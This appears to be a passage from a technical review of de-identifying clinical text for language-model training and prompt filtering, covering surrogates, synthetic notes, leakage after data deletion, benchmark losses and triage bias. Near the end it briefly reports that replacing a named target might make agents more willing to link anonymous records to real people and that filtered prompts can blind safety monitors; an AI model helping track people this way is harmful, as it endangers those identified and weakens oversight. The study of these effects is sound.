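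Some of the gain may not come from realistic surrogates, however. In XLM-RoBERTa base, F1 for professions rose from 91.9 to 96.7, even though the list of masks that Landes and colleagues replaced has no entry for professions. Professions make up only 345 words of the test set. The comparison favours masks in one respect, though, because the team chose its pretraining settings using the masked text and then used them for every model.

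Training with surrogates led RoBERTa large to mistake ordinary terms for hospitals more often than training with masks did. These terms included Medtronic, a medical device maker, and TSH, a thyroid hormone. Only 7.2% of the hospital names in i2b2 appeared on the team's list of surrogate hospitals. But the model trained with surrogates recognized "Gleason" as a prostate cancer score, while the model trained with masks took it for an identifier.

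Landes and colleagues also removed words from notes and had the pretrained models fill the gaps. In place of an obstetrician's name after "Dr.", the model trained on masks supplied an asterisk and the model trained on surrogates supplied "Jones". The first model had learned to predict masks from the masked text. Fine-tuning on i2b2, which contains realistic names, apparently corrected most of this before the test. A model that writes text may get no such correction, and would then put asterisks and brackets into its output. Having a model trained on redacted text fill gaps in a few dozen ordinary sentences is therefore an easy way to check for this problem.

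### How to draw surrogates

A program that inserts surrogates needs a rule for handling repeated mentions of the same person. Osborne and colleagues compared three such rules and illustrated them with six mentions of a woman called Sandy.

| Mention of Sandy | Consistent | Random | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sara | Kim | Sara |
| 2 | Sara | Nisha | Sara |
| 3 | Sara | Cathy | Ann |
| 4 | Sara | Maria | Maria |
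| 5 | Sara | Hannah | Maria |
| 6 | Sara | Lin | Maria |

The consistent rule always repeats the previous surrogate, and the random rule always draws a new one. The Markov rule repeats the previous surrogate with probability ½ and otherwise draws again. Under the Markov rule, the chance that six mentions all keep one name by repetition is (½)⁵, or about 3%.

Changing names is meant to hide the ones that the software misses. Osborne and colleagues count a missed name as hidden if it occurs no more often than the most repeated surrogate. In the Markov column, "Maria" occurs three times, so up to three missed mentions of "Sandy" would stay hidden. In the random column only one would, and in the consistent column none. The team simulated misses in notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, each of which contains hundreds of highly identifying details. When the software missed 0.1% of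 these details, 27.1% of documents exposed one under the consistent rule and 0.1% under the Markov rule.

The drawback is that readers can no longer tell the people in a note apart. In the line about Margaret Doyle, her daughter and the warfarin, if a program gave each mention of Margaret a different name, readers couldn't tell how many women the note describes. Osborne and colleagues tested for this problem by fine-tuning a clinical language model to decide whether a medical finding concerned the patient or somebody else. F1 was 0.914 on the original text, 0.918 with consistent surrogates, 0.926 with random ones and 0.927 with the Markov rule. It was highest, at 0.936, when they replaced identifiers with plain category labels.

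These scores show no sign of harm, but they are limited evidence. The team appears to have trained and tested each model on the same version of the text, so the scores can't show how a model trained on shifting names handles a raw note with stable ones. Their statistical test checks whether the scores look like draws from a normal distribution, which can't establish that the versions work equally well. An older program with hand-written rules did change its judgments about context slightly when the names shifted. Until someone trains models on one version and tests them on the other, consistent surrogates are the safer choice for a model that must track who did what, and the Markov rule suits text whose main risk is exposure.

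Surrogates should be consistent within a document but vary across the collection. In a second test, on 160 training documents, Sadani and Kumar compared two sources of surrogates. One was faker, a program that picks values at random from long lists. The other used a small language model to invent names, addresses and dates, with faker supplying the rest. The language model's text was more natural by the usual measure, how well another language model can predict it. Yet detectors trained on it had an F1 of 0.346, compared with 0.506 for faker and 0.908 for the original documents.

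Lack of variety explains the result. Across 274 mentions of people, the language model used 10 different names and faker used 31. Across 162 addresses, the language model used 6 different replacements and faker used 18. The language model copied its five most common names from examples in its prompt. In an earlier trial with a fixed set of examples, it replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson" each time.

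A developer can detect this before training by dividing the number of distinct surrogates by the number of mentions for each type of identifier, then comparing the result with the same ratio for real identifiers in raw text. After training, the warning sign is high precision with low recall. In Sadani and Kumar's larger test with faker, precision was 0.984 and recall was 0.493.

### Synthetic text

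Synthetic notes come already labelled and can be shared freely if their generator has not copied details of real patients. Their weakness is that their form and content depend on the generator. Cornelius and Rinaldi had five language models write short medical passages over 30 rounds, with a sixth model grading each passage. From the second round on, the prompts included ten highly graded passages from earlier rounds. The team trained a separate detector for each type of identifier and tested it on other synthetic passages and on i2b2. The table gives the F1 scores.

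| Identifier | Synthetic test, 20,000 training passages | i2b2, 1,000 passages | i2b2, 10,000 passages | i2b2, 20,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.875 | 0.189 | 0.309 | 0.304 |
| Dates | 0.945 | 0.309 | 0.413 | 0.430 |
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.103 |
| Addresses | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

Adding more synthetic text soon stopped helping with names and addresses. Doubling the passages from 10,000 to 20,000 raised F1 for names on the synthetic test from 0.835 to 0.875, while the score on i2b2 fell from 0.309 to 0.304. A developer who checked only the synthetic test would have thought the detector was still improving. Keeping only the top-graded passages helped with names and dates but barely helped with addresses and contact details. The grading model graded passages on how realistic they seemed, which did not measure whether the collection covered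 the ways hospitals write addresses.

Detectors trained on 20,000 examples from Ai4Privacy, another synthetic dataset, did better, with an F1 on i2b2 of 0.644 for names and 0.361 for addresses. Ai4Privacy is public and has nearly three times the vocabulary of the synthetic name passages. Its makers have not published their method, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain, but the result fits the evidence from surrogates that variety matters.

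Even i2b2 is sanitized text. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020) explain in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* that its makers labelled the identifiers by hand and replaced them with realistic surrogates before release. Scores on i2b2 therefore measure how well a system finds invented names in real clinical prose. Cornelius and Rinaldi tested transfer from synthetic text to surrogate text, and the benchmark results of Landes and colleagues also come from surrogates. If the surrogates are more regular than the identifiers they replace, as they were in the Vanderbilt experiment, a detector might score even lower than 0.304 on the original names, but nobody outside the hospitals can check this.

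A hospital can do this check on its own notes with a modest amount of labelling. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (2019) combines the i2b2 records with notes from University of Florida Health. Three annotators labelled 500 local notes, sampled from 39 types so that progress notes and radiology reports would not dominate, and the team set aside 200 for testing.

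### Measuring how far synthetic text has drifted

Of the drift measures that Cornelius and Rinaldi computed, the best predictor of a loss in F1 was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs. If a word's share is p in one collection and q in the other, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of two collections is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the collections have no words in common. Suppose synthetic addresses always end in "Street", while half of the real ones end in "Street" and half in "St". The divergence between the two sets of endings is about 0.31. Other measures compare how much vocabulary two collections share, or convert sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare where those lists cluster.

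The team correlated each measure with the F1 lost by training on synthetic text, relative to the best detector trained on real text. Measures of meaning had correlations of about 0.50, close to the 0.54 for divergence, while measures of punctuation and capital letters showed no clear pattern. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between testing on the same kind of text as the training collection and testing on another collection. A developer already knows which of these situations applies, so 0.54 probably overstates how well the measures rank several unfamiliar test sets.

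The measures were better at comparing variants of one synthetic dataset, such as versions with different generators, grade thresholds or proportions of real text. In these comparisons, vocabulary overlap had a correlation of −0.78 with the loss, explaining about 61% of its variation. Drift is therefore more useful for choosing between two drafts of a synthetic dataset than for deciding whether either is safe to use. A draft that shares few words with a sample of raw notes is a poor candidate.

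### Why synthetic training can lose in one clinic and win in another

Synthetic text worked far better for Hellemans and colleagues. On notes from the Antwerp hospital, their detector trained on synthetic text had recall within 3 points of the one trained on hospital data.

They drew the invented identifiers from Belgian lists, varied the format of the notes, and added text that resembles identifiers but isn't, such as laboratory results, device numbers and diseases named after people. They labelled all the identifiers in a note, while Cornelius and Rinaldi labelled one type at a time and left the others unmarked. They also scored more leniently than Cornelius and Rinaldi, who gave no credit for a partly marked address. The two studies can both be right, because "synthetic text" covers material of very different quality and the tests differ in strictness.

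The ranking of the two detectors reversed on the general practice's notes, where the hospital's conventions no longer helped the hospital-trained detector. The tests with altered names, dates and ages support this explanation. Across all three test sets, the alterations lowered recall by an average of 2.96 points for the hospital-trained detector and 1.25 points for the synthetic-trained one.

In the general practice's notes, the synthetic-trained detector also removed 1.22% of the text that identified nobody, compared with 0.29% for the hospital-trained detector. Marking more text tends to catch more identifiers, so part of the synthetic-trained detector's 3.3-point lead may reflect a lower threshold rather than a better ability to recognize them. It assigned the right category to 79.3% of the identifiers it found in these notes, while the hospital-trained detector did so for 89.8% of those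 it found. A wrong category does no harm if the identifiers are then redacted, but if they are replaced with surrogates, a mislabelled date may be replaced with a house number.

### Adding synthetic text to real text

Training on a mix of hospital notes and synthetic ones might combine the realism of the former with the variety of the latter. Hellemans and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Cornelius and Rinaldi tested it and found that training sets with 20 to 60% synthetic text gave a higher F1 on unfamiliar collections than real text alone, for all four types of identifier. The relative gain was largest for dates. Above 80% synthetic text, scores levelled off or fell.

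The real text in these mixtures came from short legal documents. Detectors trained only on those documents had an F1 on i2b2 of 0.241 for names and zero for contact details, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The finding supports adding synthetic medical notes when the only real text available comes from another field, but it does not show that a hospital with its own labelled notes would benefit from adding them.

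Brundage's veterinary experiments cover that second situation. The benefit of adding synthetic notes largely disappeared once every detector trained for the same number of steps. Detectors trained on mostly synthetic mixtures found identifiers less accurately and exposed at least as many documents.

Brundage's synthetic notes differed from the real ones in ways that help explain this. The prompt asked the language model to stay within 30% of the length of a real note, but the median synthetic note had 36 words and the median real one 57. Every synthetic note that contained an identifier contained a person's name, compared with 76% of such notes in the real training set. No synthetic note repeated an identifier, while about 15% of the real ones did. Places made up 4.9% of the identifiers in the real notes and 0.8% in the synthetic ones. A detector trained mostly on synthetic notes therefore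 has few examples of notes that mention a town but no person's name.

Brundage also varied the share of synthetic notes that contained no identifiers. Increasing it raised F1 because the detectors produced fewer false positives. But recall for the rarer types of identifier fell, and more documents kept an identifier that should have been removed, so the mixture with the best F1 was not the safest. It makes more sense to keep every real note, add synthetic notes for the types and formats missing from the real ones, and choose the proportion by counting how many documents in a labelled sample of raw text would still expose an identifier.

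### How removing some people's data affects others

Sanitizing usually leaves some identifiers behind, and a model trained on the sanitized text may leak them at a different rate than one trained on the original. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, using email addresses from the public Enron archive. They inserted each address once into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 short snippets of web text to continue and recorded every training address it output.

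Next they deleted those addresses from the training text, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The new model wrote addresses that the earlier one had not. The prompts produced no more addresses after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Retraining can change a model's output even if the data stay the same, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full set of addresses as controls. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than the controls. The newly exposed addresses were probably already close to being revealed before the deletion, because the first model could predict them more easily than the addresses that never appeared.

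Adding personal data raised the risk too. The team generated text by picking each next word or word fragment at random from the 40 most likely. A model trained on half of the addresses wrote 57 of them, and a model trained on all of them wrote 283. The extra leaks included addresses that were in both models' training data. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on additional addresses leaked more of the earlier ones, and in one case the number rose about 7.5-fold.

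The two findings are compatible because deleting addresses can reduce the total that a model leaks and still expose particular people whose addresses were safe before. Similar names seem to be part of the reason for this exposure. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 addresses that a model could not reproduce soon after seeing them but could after further training. When they removed the later passages that contained the same names and repeated that training, the model could reproduce only 10 of the 177.

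This raises a possible problem with surrogates that nobody has tested. If the software misses a real address, invented addresses with the same first name might make the model more likely to reproduce the real one. Redaction would avoid the problem but lose the training value that surrogates provide. The experiments cover only email addresses and use models that are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown. A developer should still test the final model for every identifier known to remain in its training text, including those that an earlier version did not leak, and should use several sampling methods, because one set of prompts can miss addresses that another would extract.

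## Removing identifiers from what a deployed model reads

Companies that send text to another firm's language model often filter it first to keep customers' names and addresses out of that firm's logs. The model was trained on raw text, but its prompts contain placeholders or surrogates, which is the S(r,p) case of the four pairings. The company can measure the filter's effect by running the paired test with and without it.

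### How a prompt filter works

Suppose a woman writes: "My mother, Margaret Doyle, is 91. She fell this morning and last took warfarin on 1 March. Should my sister Ruth take her to Hillcrest Hospital?" A typical filter handles the message in four steps.

1. It looks for identifiers. Regular expressions, which are patterns for text with a fixed format, find phone numbers, email addresses and dates. A small model on the company's own computers finds names.
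2. It replaces each identifier and records the replacement in a private table. The message now asks whether PERSON-2 should take PERSON-1, who is AGE-1 and last took warfarin on DATE-1, to HOSPITAL-1.
3. It sends this version to the language model, which might answer that PERSON-2 should take PERSON-1 to HOSPITAL-1 at once.
4. It looks up the placeholders in the table and puts the originals back, so the woman reads that Ruth should take Margaret Doyle to Hillcrest Hospital at once.

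Chat applications usually resend the earlier conversation with every new message, so a filter that cleaned only the newest message would send the real names to the model one turn later. *SurrogateShield* therefore keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the model.

Surrogates make it harder to restore the real identifiers in the model's answer. If the filter replaced the user's name with "Ashley Wise", the model may answer with "Ashley" alone, so the program also searches for parts of names. It limits this search to surrogates it has not already restored, because otherwise it could replace the "Ashley" in "Ashley County" with the user's real name.

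Most of the difficulty is in detecting identifiers. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on 100 invented resumes. One filter, which combined regular expressions with a search for the applicant's own name, caught 88.9% of the identifiers but missed every referee's name. The other three added a name-recognition model and caught everything, and even the slowest added only about 38 milliseconds to a request that takes nine seconds. These three would have mistaken the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person if the team had not written a list of exceptions. All four filters give "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different numbers, so the deployed model may read one applicant as two people.

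The resumes were short and shared a layout. On more varied invented text, *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar filter left 7% of personal details fully readable. The filter did worst on indirect descriptions such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". In 95% of these, at least four consecutive characters of the identifying phrase remained, though this is a strict test because a long phrase can fail it even when most of the phrase is removed.

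### Eleven benchmarks with and without placeholders

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how a filter affects models' answers. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, first in the original wording and then with consistent placeholders, so that "London" became LOC-1 throughout a question. The filter also put placeholders in any worked examples in the prompt, and it restored the original words in each answer before scoring. The table gives the scores before and after filtering, with averages calculated from them.

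| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
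| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| MedQA (medical exam) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
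| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| RGB (answers from retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| WMT 2014 (English to German) | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
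| Average change, in points | −6.8 | −2.3 | −5.2 | −4.3 | −6.9 |
| Average change without RGB | −2.7 | −0.3 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −3.2 |

Most of the losses are small. Scores on MuSR hardly changed, while every model lost 3 to 7 points on MedQA. On 500 medical questions, a fall of 5 points is a net loss of about 25 correct answers. The paper does not report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, and the paired test requires both counts.

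RGB is the exception, with GPT-4o mini falling from 0.80 to 0.32 and the other models losing between 22 and 44 points. Deußer and colleagues think that placeholders hide the specific names a model needs to combine information from several documents. The number of replacements can't be the reason, because the filter found 79 entities in an average RGB prompt and 67 in an average MuSR prompt. But the RGB prompts contained about 35 different entities and the MuSR prompts about 9, and 35 labels are harder to keep apart. Across all eleven benchmarks, Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the loss and either count, though a test with so few benchmarks could easily miss one.

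They also conclude that filtering lowers the scores of more capable models more, but the evidence for this is weak. The two models with the highest average scores, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini, did lose the most, but more than half of each loss comes from RGB. Without RGB, those two lost about 3 points and the two middle models lost just over 2. Teuken-7B's scores could not fall much, because it scored close to zero on two benchmarks before any filtering.

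### Replacement methods and notices

Deußer and colleagues then compared five ways of replacing identifiers, using GPT-4o mini on MedQA, MuSR and RGB. Depending on the method, "London" became a numbered placeholder, a consistent random string ("Xj92Lp"), a partial mask ("Lo\*\*\*\*") or an unnumbered label ("[CITY]"), or was simply redacted. The first three methods keep London distinct from Berlin and generally did better than the other two. On MuSR, the score was 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with unnumbered labels and 0.52 with redaction. The paper reports the score on the original text as 0.73 in this comparison and 0.70 in the main results, so numbered placeholders lowered the score by 0.03 or not at all.

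Random strings and partial masks did about as well as placeholders or slightly worse, except on RGB, where partial masks did much worse. Partial masks also protect identifiers poorly, since almost any reader of a text about England would guess that "Lo\*\*\*\*" is London.

Part of the drop in score from unnumbered labels and redaction comes from the filter's last step, which puts the original identifiers back. If the model answers "[CITY]", the program cannot determine which city to restore, and the answer scores zero even if the reasoning was sound. Users would have the same problem with advice such as "[REDACTED] should take [REDACTED] to hospital", because they couldn't tell who was meant.

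The comparison leaves out realistic surrogates, which several filters use. *SurrogateShield* reports that its surrogates keep prompts closer to the originals than placeholders do, with an average similarity of 0.95 against 0.82. But this score compares the two versions of the prompt, not the answers. If a surrogate replaces the user's city with a different one, the prompt could score very well and still get a useless reply.

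Telling the model about the filter left scores about the same on all three benchmarks. Deußer and colleagues put a short or a long notice before the filtered prompts, explaining that the text had been anonymized and might be missing some context. In both versions, they asked for the best possible answer anyway. They did not explain that identical labels refer to the same person or place, or invite the model to ask for a missing detail, which is often the safest response to a medical question. A notice that included both might work better, but would need to be tested separately.

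### How much of the loss comes from removing personal data

The filter in this experiment removed much more than personal data. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In another question, the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40. The filter hid both amounts, and the model answered that the euro had fallen. Neither question mentions a person. The losses in the table therefore combine the effect of removing personal data with the effect of removing other information, and a filter restricted to personal identifiers might cause smaller losses.

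*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of language models as de-identification tools, warns that faulty de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. It found only one earlier study that measured how much clinical information remains after de-identification.

An altered MedQA question shows how serious such an error can be. A 30-year-old man is infertile, has had repeated respiratory infections, and has no audible heartbeat in the usual place on the left. The task is to choose which of four classes of protein is probably faulty. The filter labelled three of the four as products and replaced them with PROD-1, PROD-2 and PROD-3, hiding the correct answer. It also changed "his wife" to an invented name, Azalea Kahler.

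The model chose a wrong protein in the original version. In the filtered version, it leaned towards the only option it could still read, but warned that it could not verify the answer without knowing what the labels meant. The paper scores this as correct, although the answer in its own key is one of the hidden options. The warning was the most useful part of the reply, but exam scoring does not count it. A filter that made the same mistake with a patient's message could hide the names of two medicines the patient wants to take together.

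Scoring caused another false gain. On a question about a Mars rover, the model got no credit for "D: a smaller weight and the same mass", but full credit for "D" after filtering.

The benchmarks measure ability, not safety. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After filtering, TruthfulQA scores rose by 1 to 8 points for four of the models and fell by 1 point for GPT-4o mini. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names trigger false associations and that removing them helps, but did not test this. Vaguer questions may also lead to vaguer answers, which are less often false. In one case the filter replaced "Europe" in a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The model answered "COUNTRY NAME", a label the filter had never used.

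### Results from newer models and other tasks

All five models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. The few newer tests have mixed results. *Anonpsy* (2026) reports that GPT-5's diagnoses of 90 psychiatric cases did not differ significantly between the original and anonymized narratives. However, its method rewrites the patient's story and keeps the clinical structure, which is less disruptive than inserting labels, and a sample of 90 may be too small to detect a moderate loss.

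In *CIPHER*, Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,427 questions about police reports, financial complaints and hospital discharge notes. They tested five models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3 Next 80B, on redacted records and on versions with the gaps filled. Filling the gaps helped some combinations of model and method and hurt others, apparently because the added details were sometimes evidence and sometimes distracting. The filled complaints and hospital notes contained surrogate values because the real ones were unavailable, so most of this experiment can't show how much worse models do on filtered text than on raw text. The tasks were very hard, and no combination scored above 49 out of 100.

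The strongest evidence that filtering can be harmless comes from older, smaller models. *Redakto* describes classifiers trained on unredacted court documents to predict whether a state had violated someone's human rights. Their scores fell by at most 3 points on redacted documents. The documents contained about 86 identifiers each, slightly more than the RGB prompts on which GPT-4o mini lost 48 points. A violation seldom depends on the applicant's name, whereas the answer to a question about retrieved documents is often a name.

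### Advice that depends on age or sex

In the closest test of safety-relevant advice, *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency department cases on a five-level scale. The cases combined real symptoms, vital signs and medications from a Boston hospital with invented first names. In one condition, they deleted the line with the patient's name, age and gender. They measured agreement with the hospital's own ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

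Agreement fell for all five models, from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini-3-Flash, from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron-3-Super, and by between 0.04 and 0.09 for the other three. Removing age is probably part of the reason, because age matters medically. Young and Matthews ran a version that kept the age for two of the models, but for that version they report how often the ratings changed, not how well they agreed with the hospital's. The hospital's ratings may be biased too, so lower agreement does not always mean worse care.

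Some of these models also gave inconsistent ratings. Young and Matthews made a second copy of nearly every case with the patient's gender and name switched. Removing the identifying line should make the two copies identical, yet Nemotron-3-Super still gave different ratings to 63.5% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 to 11.9%. A paired test of such a model needs a repeat run on identical text to measure this inconsistency.

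A patient's stated age and gender can largely determine a model's advice. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same complaint of a two-week headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Wong varied only the stated age and gender, with 30 runs for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 25-year-old women to the emergency room in 6.7% of runs, 25-year-old men in 96.7%, and 38-year-old women in 100%. For the young women, it diagnosed a pressure disorder common in that group, which doctors usually manage outside hospital. Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent investigation either way, though no clinicians rated the answers.

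Prompt filters alter these details. In a clinical example from *Redakto*, "54-year-old" becomes [DATE]. *SurrogateShield* replaces a stated gender with an expression from a list that includes both "male" and "she/her", so it could describe a woman as a man. In Wong's test, that change would have changed how often a 25-year-old was sent to the emergency room from almost never to almost always.

Removing a detail can also improve the advice. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the emergency room for 73.3% of 38-year-old women, but for 100% of 38-year-olds when the prompt omitted gender. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) argues that hiding sex and race may suit triage but could harm diagnosis, because some symptoms differ between the sexes. Wong did not test prompts without an age, so the effect of hiding age remains unknown.

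A filter designed for medical text still has to handle details that are both identifying and diagnostic. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for the best anonymizing instructions for each task. One resulting instruction for MedQA requires keeping every diagnostic fact but also generalizing age and gender, although both can be diagnostic. With one anonymizing model, the tuned instruction raised the privacy score from 3.5 to 24.6 but lowered accuracy on the medical questions from 58.6% to 45.9%. With another model, tuning improved both scores.

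### Places, relationships and refusals

A model needs to know a user's location to refer them to local help. *SurrogateShield* normally makes only a small change to an address when a user asks for a nearby pharmacy or restaurant. If the message mentions domestic violence, a shelter or mental health, however, the filter replaces the location completely, because revealing it could endanger the user. If a woman in Tempe asks for a shelter, the filter might send the model "Dayton" instead. The model may then recommend a shelter in Dayton, and the restoring step will change "Dayton" back to "Tempe", so she would read a recommendation for a shelter that does not exist in her city.

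Relationships and times can matter just as much. As with the redacted child protection reports, a filter that replaces "my daughter" with a name can hide that the victim is a child. If someone has taken too many tablets, the urgency depends on how long ago they took them, and that information is lost when the filter replaces the time with "DATE-1".

Naming a person in a request may make a model more likely to refuse it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether AI agents would link anonymous records to real people. When the records held locations and times, GPT-5 never refused in one version of the task but refused 25% of the time in another. The paper's proposed explanation is that a named target makes the request look like surveillance. If so, a filter that replaces the name with PERSON-1 could make the model more willing to help track someone. The experiment did not include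 a filter, and Claude 4.5 almost never refused in either version, so these results are only a reason to test whether filters have this effect.

There appears to be no published test of whether a prompt filter changes refusals or privacy behaviour. For urgent-care advice, the nearest evidence is Young and Matthews's experiment, which deleted one line from each case and did not run a real filter. Loiseau and colleagues warn that anonymizing text can remove signals that content moderation and safety monitoring use, so a monitor that reads only filtered prompts may miss a threat against a particular person.

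A company can run the missing test with the filter it plans to use. Some test messages should have a safe answer that depends on an age, a time, a place, a relationship or a name. The testers should judge the answers after the filter has restored the original details, because an error like the one about the shelter appears only then.

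## Dates, ages and images in de-identified health records

Many hospital models read tables of measurements or scans instead of text, and de-identification changes these records too. It shifts dates, puts the oldest patients into a single age group and removes faces from scans. Some of these changes remove information the model could use, while others remove information testers need. A model can then look safe because nobody can run the test that would reveal its failures.

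### Shifted dates hide the calendar year

The MIMIC-III collection covers intensive care in Boston from 2001 to 2012, but its dates fall between 2100 and 2200. De-identification shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random offset, which preserves the intervals between them, but each patient gets a different offset. For example, if one patient arrived in 2003 and another in 2010, offsets of 148 and 102 years would move their arrivals to 2151 and 2112. The earlier patient would then appear to arrive 39 years after the later one, so users of the data can't sort patients by their true year of arrival.

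Researchers who can't see the real dates in de-identified records divide patients into training and test sets at random, which puts patients from 2003 and 2010 in both. The test then measures performance on years that the model has already learned from. A deployed model doesn't have this advantage, because its patients arrive after its training data ends.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the size of the advantage. Under a restricted agreement, they obtained the true year of care for 21,877 intensive care stays. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay, including 181 kinds of laboratory result and vital sign, to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to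 a randomly chosen patient who survived. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.82 with a random split. Nestor and colleagues then tested it on each year from 2003 onwards, training it only on earlier years. Its average AUROC across those years fell to 0.76.

The failure was much larger than that average after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. The new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045, so a model trained on earlier years relied on an item that was now always empty. The random forest's AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year.

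Nestor and colleagues reduced the problem by manually sorting the 181 items into 68 clinical categories, so that both codes counted as heart rate. The table compares the original codes with these categories for models trained on all earlier years. GRU-D is a neural network designed for records with many missing values.

| Model | Average AUROC, original codes | Average AUROC, categories | Largest drop, original codes | Largest drop, categories |
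|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With the categories, the random forest scored 0.86 on a random split, close to its true average of 0.85. A second task, predicting stays of more than three days, showed a similar but smaller effect. The random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with the original codes and 0.03 with the categories.

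Date shifting concealed the failure in 2008, because a random split gives the model examples of both sets of codes. It didn't cause the failure, since a new record system would harm a model trained on fully identified records just as much. Smaller training sets may also explain some of the difference between 0.82 and 0.76, because the model tested on 2003 had only two years of data to learn from. This effect is probably small, as scores with the clinical categories stayed steady while the training data grew tenfold.

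Users of the public data can split the timeline only once, at 2008. The item codes identify which record system a stay came from, so a developer can train on stays from the old system and test on stays from the new one.

Hospitals can build a better test set by splitting records by year before they shift the dates. *RMS*, a 2025 paper on monitoring breathing in intensive care, describes this approach. Its training patients come from 2008 to 2018 and its test patients from 2018 and 2019, and the team de-identified the two sets separately. The date offsets also preserve the season, the day of the week and the time of day. The team converted measurements to the latest unit in use, since an old unit could reveal when a patient was treated. This conversion weakens the test because it removes a kind of change that could cause errors in a live model.

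Shifting dates can also remove information that a model needs. Because every patient has a different offset, the records no longer show which patients were in hospital together. A model that predicts infections therefore can't use the number of infected patients on a ward in a given week, which may be one of the best predictors.

### What changes between a research archive and a live feed

A model is usually trained on archived data and then run on a live feed, and the two can differ even without de-identification. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured this difference at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their model predicts which inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no features, ten of which describe how common the infection already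 is on the ward or in the hospital. It was trained on 175,934 hospital stays between 2013 and 2017.

The training data came from a research database that receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them. Live predictions needed a faster feed, with a delay of under eight hours. From July 2020 to June 2021, the model used this feed to score inpatients every day without showing clinicians the results. The team later extracted the same patients' records from the research database. This produced three sets of scores from the same unchanged model.

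| Test data | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

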